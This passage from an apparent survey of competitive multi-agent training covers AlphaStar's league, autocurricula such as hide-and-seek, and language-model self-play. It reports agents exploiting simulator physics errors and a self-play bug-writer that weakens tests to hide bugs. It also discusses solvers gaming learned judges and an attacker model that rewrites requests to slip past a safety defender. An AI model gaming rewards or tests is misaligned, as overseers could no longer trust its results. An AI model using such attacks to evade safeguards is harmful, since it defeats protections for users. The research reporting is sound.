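DeepMind included the human data mainly to help with exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. It would have to carry out a long and precise sequence of actions by chance before aircraft became useful. A fixed reference point may also have helped prevent cycles. In the disc game, adding a pull toward the center turns endless circling into an inward spiral, and a pull toward any other fixed point would also make the agent settle. It is hard to tell whether the penalty had this effect in AlphaStar, but if AlphaStar avoided cycles, the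 league may not be the only reason.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components by removing some of them in a simplified setup with one map, one race and training limited to 10 billion steps. At the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps per second, that training would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full run.

With only main agents in the league, the main agent reached an Elo rating of 1540 against a set of test agents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The researchers also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each side chooses optimally which of its agents to use, at random if that helps. It rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both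 kinds of exploiter.

The rise from 6% to 62% probably overstates the benefit. Having more agents to choose from can never hurt a side in this kind of contest, so adding exploiters can improve the league's result even if the main agents are no better. The Elo ratings avoid this problem because they measure only the main agent. But the test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and a main agent that had practiced against league exploiters would be better prepared for them.

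Another experiment varied the choice of opponents in a league without exploiters:

| Training opponents | Elo against test agents |
|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritized past players | 1540 |
| Self-play only | 1519 |
| Prioritized past players only | 1273 |
| All past players equally | 1143 |

Self-play's Elo is nearly as high as the combination's, and fictitious play's is by far the lowest. But the researchers also measured the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% for self-play and about 70% for the three methods that included past players. The self-play agent was forgetting how to beat some of its past versions, a problem OpenAI had called strategy collapse, and a rating against outside opponents barely reflects it.

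The two results explain why both programs mixed self-play with training against past players. Agents trained only by self-play learn fast but forget old skills, while agents trained only against past players keep those skills but learn slowly. In this test, the mix gave AlphaStar the advantages of both, although two days of training is too short to measure how much an agent would forget in six weeks.

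Human data made a larger difference than the choice of opponents. Without human data, the Elo rating was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised it to 1020, the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1400, and the rewards for human build orders raised it to 1540. The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points.

### Did the league go around in circles?

DeepMind tested the final agents on the game's official online service, where their opponents didn't know they were facing a program. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players and reached the highest league, Grandmaster, with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches don't directly measure whether a person could learn to exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly.

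DeepMind tested for cycling by holding a tournament among all the players in the AlphaStar league. They computed the Nash equilibrium of the players that existed at each point in training, and it put most of its weight on recent players. For example, one player joined on day 20 and stayed in the equilibrium for five days, until it was completely dominated by newer players. If the main agents had been going through a long cycle of strategies, old players would have become useful again and reappeared in the equilibrium.

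The league as a whole still contained many cycles. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, the researchers found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors loops that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The smaller number of main agents can't account for this difference. If the three main agents saved copies on schedule for 44 days, they left well over 200 players, which make more than 3 million possible trios, and fewer than one in 10,000 of those was a loop.

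This is good evidence that the main agents didn't forget how to beat their predecessors, but it doesn't rule out that an agent outside the league could beat them. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, if scissors is missing from the payoff table, paper looks like steady progress over rock.

The main agents also kept improving against 17 test strategies that they hadn't met in training, such as building cannons near the enemy's base early in the game. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents were getting more robust. But the exploiters may also have had too little time to train, because each one started again from the imitation network and had at most 4 billion steps, about a day, to catch up with main agents that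 had been training for weeks. The results against the test strategies don't have this problem, but people chose those strategies by hand, so they are unlikely to include an attack that nobody had thought of.

### Response oracles and rectified Nash response

Fictitious play and AlphaStar's league both alternate between choosing an opponent mixture and training an agent against it. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, turn this into a general method. One starts with a few policies, plays them all against one another and writes the results in a payoff table. From the table, one computes an opponent mixture. Then one trains a new policy to be an approximate best response to that mixture, adds it to the table and repeats the process. (The "oracle" is whatever learning algorithm finds the response.)

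Training against a mixture that puts all its weight on the latest policy is self-play. With equal weights, it is a form of fictitious play. A third option, which Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash response, is to use the Nash equilibrium of the table as the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, Nash response first adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to always play paper, so it adds scissors next. The table is then complete, and no policy can beat its equilibrium, which plays each move one third of the time. Nash response needs only two additions, whereas fictitious play was still 0.08 away from equilibrium after 109 rounds. In StarCraft II, every addition means training a neural network, and nobody knows how many additions a complete table would need.

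Balduzzi and colleagues also developed a variant, rectified Nash response, that trains several agents at each stage. Each agent in the equilibrium trains to do better against the other members that it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock would train against scissors but not paper. This is almost the opposite of AlphaStar's rule for main agents, which has them train against opponents they lose to. DeepMind needed a single agent that could hold up against any opponent, whereas in rectified Nash response each agent can specialize because other members of the population can make up for its weaknesses.

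Balduzzi and colleagues tested these methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and on a continuous version of it. Both games have many cycles. Rectified Nash response produced the strongest populations, Nash response and equal weights came next with similar results, and plain self-play was far behind. They judged the methods by the strength of the whole population, so the ranking doesn't show which method would produce the best single agent.

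### Smaller leagues and cheaper exploiters

AlphaStar's training used more than 3,000 specialized processor cores and ran up to 192,000 matches at a time. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the league with much less computing power. Their agent played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map, and their system processed training data about 30 times more slowly. They began with a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

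The main agent kept improving, but the variety of strategies collapsed. In several attempts, it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the exploiters also used few kinds of unit. Han and colleagues suspect that the exploiters couldn't explore enough. Giving them as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, an exploiter reset to the imitation network could hardly catch up with the main agent in time, and catching up got harder as the main agent improved.

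The researchers solved this by giving the exploiters a head start. Some started from networks trained to imitate only human games with a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so it was competitive but had room to improve. The researchers also wrote a few rules by hand to teach the main agent basic facts about the game, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft, and later penalized it for differing too much from its previous version.

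The full run lasted 57 days and produced 583 agents. By the end, the main agent won more than half of its games against every past agent except a few of the latest exploiters. It won all 24 games against two Master-rank players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. In week-long comparisons, main agents trained with the new exploiters were clearly stronger than those trained in the small copy of AlphaStar's league.

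Han and colleagues conclude that AlphaStar's methods can't succeed at this smaller scale without such additions. But scale wasn't the only difference, because they also used a smaller network, a weaker imitation agent and only one race. They note that games between two Zerg players offer fewer chances to discover new strategies, and that AlphaStar's own Zerg agent built the same four kinds of unit in all its games against human Zerg players. Even a large league may therefore produce an agent with a rather narrow style.

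If exploiters are the bottleneck, one can try to make them learn faster. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the fact that an exploiter's target is a frozen network whose inner workings are available. Many game-playing networks estimate how well they expect to do from each position. In a zero-sum game, a position that looks bad to the target should be good for the exploiter, so the exploiter gets an extra reward for reaching it:

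$$R_{\text{minimax}} = R - \alpha\gamma\max_a Q(s', a)$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward, $Q(s',a)$ is the target's estimate of its prospects if it takes action $a$ in the new position $s'$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ weights the estimate. The extra term drops out at the end of a game. The exploiter now gets feedback on a move before the game ends.

In tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, this exploiter learned much faster than one with only the ordinary reward. A version that relied on the estimate alone did equally well in tic-tac-toe, where the estimate was exact, but failed in Connect 4, where it came from a search only three moves deep. This could be a problem in leagues, where the most valuable weaknesses to find are positions that the target wrongly evaluates as safe. The extra reward would discourage the exploiter from reaching those positions. Bairamian and colleagues keep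 $\alpha$ small because the target's estimates can be wrong.

They also mention DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, as an alternative that doesn't use a league. It searches for a Nash equilibrium by adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The penalty has an effect similar to the pull toward the center in the disc game, but in DeepNash it is central to the method rather than an aid to exploration.

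In the Core War experiments of 2026, keeping past champions as opponents also reduced cycling. But the programs improved against opponents from outside the training even without past champions, much as AlphaStar's self-play agent earned a high Elo rating while forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself.

Other methods select the environment of a match as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which keeps a separate list of difficult environments for each past opponent. In a racing game, an opponent may be hard to beat on one track and easy on another, so pairing the hardest opponent on average with the hardest track on average may not give the hardest race. MAESTRO therefore looks for difficult combinations of opponent and environment.

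A related method, MADRID, searches for weaknesses in an agent that has finished training. Samvelyan applied it to TiZero, a leading program for simulated football. The search divided the field into 160 squares and, for the ball in each square, looked for the situation in which TiZero did worst compared with some other policy. Starting a game from such a situation can reveal mistakes that would rarely come up in complete games. One weakness it found involved the offside rule.

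## Autocurricula: agents that create each other's tasks

Engineers choose which opponents an agent meets in a league and how often. But the games also change because the opponents learn between them. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use the term "autocurriculum" for the sequence of new tasks that learning agents create for one another by adapting.

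Leibo and colleagues were trying to solve what they call the "problem problem". A single agent in a fixed environment stops learning once it has mastered that environment, so researchers have to keep inventing new ones. Their example is a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player may place white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

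### New tasks and returning tasks

Leibo and colleagues define a "challenge" as a change in how valuable one policy is compared with others, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. A researcher who trains a walking robot on flat ground, then on slopes and then on stairs has designed a curriculum. In an autocurriculum, the challenges come from other learners. When one learner changes its strategy, the others' best responses may change, and when they adapt, the first may have to adapt again.

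A stronger opponent is not always a challenge in this sense. In a strictly transitive game, a better opponent is harder to beat, but the learner still has to learn the same things. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who switches from rock to paper does pose a challenge, because the best reply changes from paper to scissors.

Rock-paper-scissors has only three such challenges, however, and they keep coming back. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". An autocurriculum can therefore be a strategy cycle, but it can also keep producing new tasks, and the skills from earlier tasks may remain useful in later ones.

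Leibo and colleagues think that memory largely determines which of these happens. Self-play systems can preserve old strategies by keeping past versions as opponents, and people can preserve them through culture. Other animals have autocurricula too, but humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, so inventions can build on one another. They offer no experiment to test this hypothesis about human evolution. They also note that forgetting can be harmless. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard move sequences used by human Go players, and later dropped some of them in favor of new variations.

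Attempts to cooperate can also create such challenges. When people share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, but together they ruin it. The group can solve this problem by punishing those who overgraze, but then everyone would prefer that someone else did the punishing. Leibo and colleagues regard this as an autocurriculum too, because solving one social problem creates the next.

The idea of an autocurriculum predates the term. In 1990, Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, alongside a population of "parasites" made up of test lists. He scored networks on how well they sorted the lists and parasites on how well they exposed networks that failed, so the tests changed as the networks improved. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that competed in pairs for control of a cube. Both their bodies and their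 behavior evolved, which produced many different ways to reach the cube or block the opponent.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab a box or ramp, and lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

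A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and -1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. The only other term was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing directly for moving a box or a ramp.

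All the agents used the same network and learned by self-play. As many as six strategies appeared, one after another:

| Stage | What the agents learned to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | At the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | After about 25 million games |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 75 million games later |
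| Ramp defense | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 10 million games later |
| Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | After 380 million games in all |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock all the boxes in place before they build | Last |

(The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their standard setup took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defense.)

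The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible because they had programmed agents to move by applying a force to themselves, even when an agent isn't touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and holds on to it therefore takes the box along when it moves.

The reward rule stayed the same throughout, but the behavior it favored kept changing. Moving a ramp wastes a seeker's time while the hiders are running around in the open. Once the hiders build forts, the seeker needs a ramp to win. When the hiders start locking the ramps in advance, the seeker can't move them at all. Nobody had to reward tool use directly, because each team's success made it worthwhile for the other. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". An agent tries something new because its old behavior has stopped working, without any special incentive to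 experiment.

The hiders' skills also accumulated. In the last stage they still built forts, and they now also locked ramps and boxes as they prepared. By contrast, a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper keeps nothing of the old strategy. The evidence for accumulation is indirect, though. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by counting how many objects the agents moved and locked, and we can't tell from these counts whether the final seekers would still do well against the hiders of an earlier stage.

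The rewards also would not have shown what the agents had learned. The hiders' average reward continued to fall even after they discovered surf defense, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box. Hiders in larger teams divided the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

### What kept the sequence going

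All six stages depended on the training setup as well as competition. In the standard setup, each update of the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of games the agents needed, but training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. The network that predicted future rewards during training also needed information about the whole play area, including what the agents couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues restricted this information, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past ramp use.

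The variety of the environment also mattered. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and there were always seven boxes of the same shape. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached only the fourth stage. With one agent on each side and no walls, there were only two stages, and in some of these runs the hiders ran away holding boxes as shields. The reward rule and the kind of opponent were the same in each case, so knowing the reward rule and that the opponent learns is not enough to predict how far an autocurriculum will go.

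The last two stages also depended on an oversight. If an agent had needed to stand on the ground to push a box, seekers could not have surfed and hiders would have had no reason to lock every box. Baker and colleagues reported that the agents were very good at finding such errors. Some hiders escaped from the play area with boxes in front of them, and other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Competition makes such discoveries likely because agents are rewarded for winning even when they exploit an error to do it.

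Even without errors, a reward rule can lead to behavior its designers didn't intend. In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Baker and colleagues think the space of strategies in hide-and-seek is bounded and that agents probably won't get beyond the six stages without a richer environment. Their agents kept creating new tasks for one another for hundreds of millions of games. The new tasks eventually ran out, as they do in the solitaire version of Go, but much later.

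### Did the agents learn anything general?

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned skills that were useful outside the game by training them further on five other tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
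|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and say how many went left and right | Slightly worse than agents trained to seek unfamiliar situations |
| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
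| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most surprising because the hiders had been building shelters since early in training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' building skills were tied too closely to hide-and-seek for further training to easily adapt them to a new purpose. They think the tasks where the agents did better probably required only the network's learned representation of its surroundings.

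They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Scores on lock and return rose with every stage and ended 20% higher than at the first. Object counting was excellent at the first stage, before the agents had learned to use any tools, and got worse later. Skill at handling objects had little connection with the stage. The autocurriculum did improve memory for places, but the other results show that an agent can develop increasingly elaborate strategies without becoming better at related tasks.

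The agents that sought unfamiliar situations also had no human-designed sequence of tasks. They moved the boxes a lot when the researchers measured unfamiliarity only by where the boxes were, but much less when the measure also included the boxes' rotation and speed or the agents' full observations. With these broader measures, a situation could be new in too many ways, most of which had nothing to do with using tools. In hide-and-seek, the researchers didn't have to specify which changes were interesting, because the agents could use the boxes to win.

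### Language models that write their own problems

In the Core War experiments, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the competing programs but did not learn. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on tasks that the models create for themselves. Their reason is much like the problem problem. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, but people normally have to collect these problems.

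Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model act as both a proposer, which writes programming puzzles, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or work out the program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the program to make sure the puzzle is valid, and then checks the solver's answer.

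The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. If a share $s$ of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer receives $1-s$, except that it gets nothing if every attempt fails. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and each has a probability $p$ of success. The proposer's average reward is then

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

where the second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail.

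| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer earns the most reward for puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver then learns to answer this kind of puzzle correctly 90% of the time, the proposer's reward for it drops from 0.65 to 0.10, and training favors harder puzzles. Python checks any given answer the same way throughout, so the proposer affects which puzzles the solver gets but not the reward for a given answer.

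Zhao and colleagues report that this training raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the puzzles were about code. Their best average score across coding and mathematics was 1.8 points above that of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. But those models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the changing puzzles. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

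Python can check an answer but provides little knowledge about the world. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A person who could learn only by interacting with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of the language, but would never learn what is in the large programs people have written in it. They apply the same criticism to R-Zero, another 2025 system, which trains a challenger together with a solver. They also report that SPICE, which draws on a collection of documents for its tasks, did better than methods without such a source.

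### Breaking and repairing software

Wei and colleagues used real software projects instead of short puzzles. In one role, their model puts a bug into a project, for example by deleting part of the code. It must show that some of the project's tests now fail, and then remove or weaken tests to hide the bug. In the other role, it receives the broken project and the missing tests, and tries to repair the code so that all the tests pass. If it fails, its faulty repair can become a new bug for it to fix.

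Running the tests is the fixed check here. The solver gets +1 if they all pass and -1 otherwise. A bug that fails the validity checks costs the bug-writer 1 point. For valid bugs, its reward is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. This doesn't change which bugs are best for it, so with eight repair attempts it should again aim for a success rate of about a quarter. (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2.)

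Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model in the same software environments on problem descriptions and tests that came from people. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training, even though it had never trained on the ordinary-language problem descriptions that the benchmarks use. This comparison is much better than the one in Absolute Zero because the starting model and training settings were the same.

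A second comparison trained a model only to repair bugs, using a fixed collection from earlier self-play. This model also did worse than full self-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that an evolving supply of bugs is essential, but the self-play model also learned by writing bugs, which requires finding the right tests and understanding how the parts of a project fit together. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra practice.

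Rewarding the bug-writer for difficulty made very little difference. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it for any valid bug, regardless of how often the solver could repair it, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the bug-writer what makes a bug hard. An autocurriculum therefore doesn't require a reward that depends on the partner. The same network wrote and repaired the bugs, so what it learned in one role could affect the other, and the bugs could still change during training.

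### Endless tasks that teach nothing new

Given enough computing power, more self-play in chess or Go should lead to stronger play. Wei and colleagues argue that this isn't true of a challenger and a solver, because the challenger may be able to earn its highest reward without the solver learning anything. For example, the challenger could add code that makes the program fail at random about three quarters of the time, and make the project so confusing that the solver can't find the cause. The solver's success rate would then stay at the level that earns the challenger the most reward.

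A challenger with less freedom could do something similar with a single type of problem. If the solver finds long multiplications hard, the challenger can give it longer numbers each time it improves. The tasks never repeat, so this is not a strategy cycle, but the solver practices only multiplication. An autocurriculum can therefore avoid strategy cycles without producing broad skill.

Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical strategies for a very capable challenger, but they did see a simpler failure in their experiments. When they only told the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and having it also undo past changes to the project worked best. They recommend basing the tasks on plentiful, varied real-world material and stopping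 before the challenger has moved far from its original instructions.

### Games between copies of a language model

A language model can also play an ordinary competitive game against itself. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a negotiation game. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The games were zero-sum and fixed rules determined who won, but a strategy's chance of winning depended on the current opponent.

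The researchers tested the models on eight sets of reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not part of the training. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7%. Other models gained less. An instruction-following version of Llama improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had already had extensive training in reasoning improved by 1.4 points.

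Liu and colleagues also trained the model against opponents that didn't learn. An opponent that moved at random was no use, and training against it collapsed. Against two fixed language models, the learner improved at first but then leveled off, and it ended with smaller gains on the reasoning problems than the self-play model. The win rates looked like this:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite: wins against Gemini | Trained by self-play: wins against its version of 16 steps earlier |
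|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They take the left-hand numbers as a sign that the learner was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits, and the right-hand numbers as a sign that it kept learning. But a learner that was simply getting better would also win more games against Gemini, and a win rate near 50% against a recent version is consistent with either progress or cycling. The reasoning tests are better evidence because they are the same for every model.

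To see how tic-tac-toe could help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues used another language model to identify habits of reasoning in the games and in the mathematical answers. Late in training, the model being trained considered cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics problems. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the problems, where this is less often useful. Some of the habits therefore seem to transfer, even though the games reward only winning.

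The rules don't guarantee good reasoning. In some games one side has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe, so the researchers subtracted each side's usual score before updating the model. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave its move, and its scores on the reasoning tests fell.

### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also make a model's answers safer. Developers usually look for prompts that get a finished model to say something harmful, and then train the model to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to do both jobs at once. The model plays the attacker by rewriting a request to make it harder to judge, then plays the defender by answering the rewritten request.

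Separate models that don't learn during the game judge whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for a harmful answer. It also loses points for refusing a harmless request, since it could otherwise win by refusing everything. The main part of the game is zero-sum, so whether an attack succeeds depends on the current defender, while the standard for a harmful answer stays the same. There are also smaller rewards for using the right format and keeping the original request's intent.

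Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. A plain refusal always scores zero, so a defender that scored below zero on some prompt could do better by refusing. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so the guarantee doesn't cover any kind of harm the judge fails to detect. Liu and colleagues also say that exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice.

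The experiments compared self-play with both of the usual alternatives. An attacker trained against a fixed defender came to rely on a few patterns, such as requests for disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. Attacks were 17.8% more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, when the defender was also learning. Across 14 safety benchmarks, a defender trained by self-play was considerably more robust than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. For models that had already had ordinary safety training, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%.

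### When the judge learns too

Work in 2026 has moved toward tasks that are harder to check. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. A judge makes it possible to train on questions that have no single right answer, but models can learn to get high scores from a learned judge without doing the task well, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues chose a Python interpreter. If the judge changes during training, the solver's score can rise because its answers have improved or because the judge gives high scores more easily, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

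## How close the analogy is

Training by competition resembles frequency-dependent selection at least in that how well an agent does depends on the others. Some kinds of training match it much more closely because they follow the same equations. The comparison includes both exact results and structural analogies, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes. An exact result has a theorem that carries solutions from one model over to another, while in a structural analogy the two models have the same form but the match needs an assumption that may fail.

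### One agent that changes

In adaptive dynamics, a slightly different mutant with positive invasion fitness occasionally replaces the resident type. In a symmetric zero-sum game, residents earn zero against one another, so the invasion fitness of a mutant $v$ among residents $x$ is $\phi(v,x)$. This fitness rises fastest in the direction $F(x)$, the slope of $\phi$ with the opponent held at $x$. Plain self-play moves in the same direction, and each update replaces both players with the new version, just as a successful mutant becomes the new resident.

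Since some mutations arise more readily than others, the general equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = C(x)\,F(x)$$

where the matrix $C$ describes how much mutants vary in each trait and which traits vary together. It can turn the population aside from $F$ but never against it. In the disc game, self-play with very small steps follows a circle. If mutations typically change one trait twice as much as the other, the circle becomes an ellipse twice as long in that direction. The population still gets nowhere.

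Evolution also finds improvements by chance, whereas a training update estimates the best direction from the games played. In a network the size of OpenAI Five's, a random change to all the parameters typically gains about one 12,600th as much as an equally large step straight up the slope. Training can therefore be much faster, although both processes climb the same slope.

### A population whose shares change

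Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove that the replicator equation and adaptive dynamics are equivalent in suitable coordinates, even though they seem to describe opposite situations. In the replicator equation, many fixed types exist at once and only their shares change.

The coordinates are those of the disc game, or of several disc games added together. Give each type $i$ a position $y_i$, and let $v(y)$ be the self-play direction at $y$. The score of type $i$ against type $j$ is then $y_i\cdot v(y_j)$. Because this is linear in the opponent's position, a type's average payoff against the whole population equals its payoff against one imaginary opponent at the population's average position $\bar y$. Putting this payoff into the replicator equation gives

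$$\frac{d\bar y}{dt} = \sum_i x_i\,y_i\,\big(y_i\cdot v(\bar y)\big) = C\,v(\bar y)$$

where $C$ is now the covariance matrix of the types' positions, a measure of how far the population is spread out in each direction. (The last step uses the fact that $\bar y$ ties with itself.) So the population's average moves as a single agent would under adaptive dynamics.

In rock-paper-scissors, the three types sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the center of the disc. When half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others, the population average lies a quarter of the way from the center to rock's corner. From there, the self-play direction is parallel to the side joining scissors and paper, toward paper. The average moves in exactly this direction, because paper gains what scissors loses. When one type is nearly extinct, the population has almost no spread perpendicular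 to the side joining the other two, so the average slows down in that direction and can't leave the triangle.

This result implies that a league can be balanced without containing any agent that is hard to beat, because the league's average strategy need not belong to any member. In a league with equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, the average strategy ties with every member on average, while each member loses to one of the others.

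The equivalence holds only for symmetric zero-sum games. With two types in such a game, either one beats the other or they always tie, so there can't be a stable mixture like the one in hawk-dove, where each type does better when it is rare. The equivalence is also limited to the disc-game coordinates and does not hold in a network's weights, so the theorem does not show that an actual training run follows the path of an evolving population.

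### One learner as a population of actions

A single learner can obey the replicator equation too, if one treats its actions as the competing types. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this in 1997 for a learning rule that the economist John Cross had proposed. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has just played action $i$ and earned $u$. It raises the probability $\pi_i$ of that action by

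$$\alpha u(1-\pi_i)$$

and lowers the probability $\pi_j$ of every other action by $\alpha u \pi_j$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. A learner with $\alpha=0.1$ starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If it plays paper and wins, paper's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.325, rock's falls to 0.45 and scissors' falls to 0.225. If it loses, the probabilities stay the same.

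Action $i$ gains probability when the learner plays it, which happens with probability $\pi_i$, and loses some whenever the learner plays anything else. If $u_i$ now stands for action $i$'s average payoff against the opponent, the average change in $\pi_i$ is

$$\alpha\pi_i u_i(1-\pi_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha\pi_j u_j\pi_i = \alpha\,\pi_i\Big(u_i-\sum_j \pi_j u_j\Big)$$

This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of shares. Against an opponent with the same probabilities, paper scores 0.625 on average and the learner as a whole scores 0.5, so the probability of playing paper rises by about 0.003 per round on average. A single win with paper raises it by 0.075, so the change from one round to the next is mostly chance. As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, the learner follows the equation over any fixed stretch of time as the steps shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't establish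 where a learner with ordinary steps will eventually end up.

*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) derives the replicator equation from several other reinforcement schemes, sometimes with a different speed for each player. Garrido-Merchán reports an extra term in the equation for a version of Q-learning, in which the learner estimates each action's value and usually picks the better ones. This term acts like mutation by pushing all actions toward equal probability. Without it, an action that has been lost does not return. For example, *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner's policy stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1.

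The ordinary policy gradient matches the replicator equation less closely. Suppose a policy has two actions, each with one adjustable number, and chooses them with probabilities proportional to $e$ raised to those numbers. The gradient then changes the probability $x$ of an action at $2x(1-x)$ times the speed of the replicator equation. This factor is 0.5 when the actions are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 1%. A rarely chosen action that has become the best reply therefore takes much longer to become common again than a rare type with the same advantage would.

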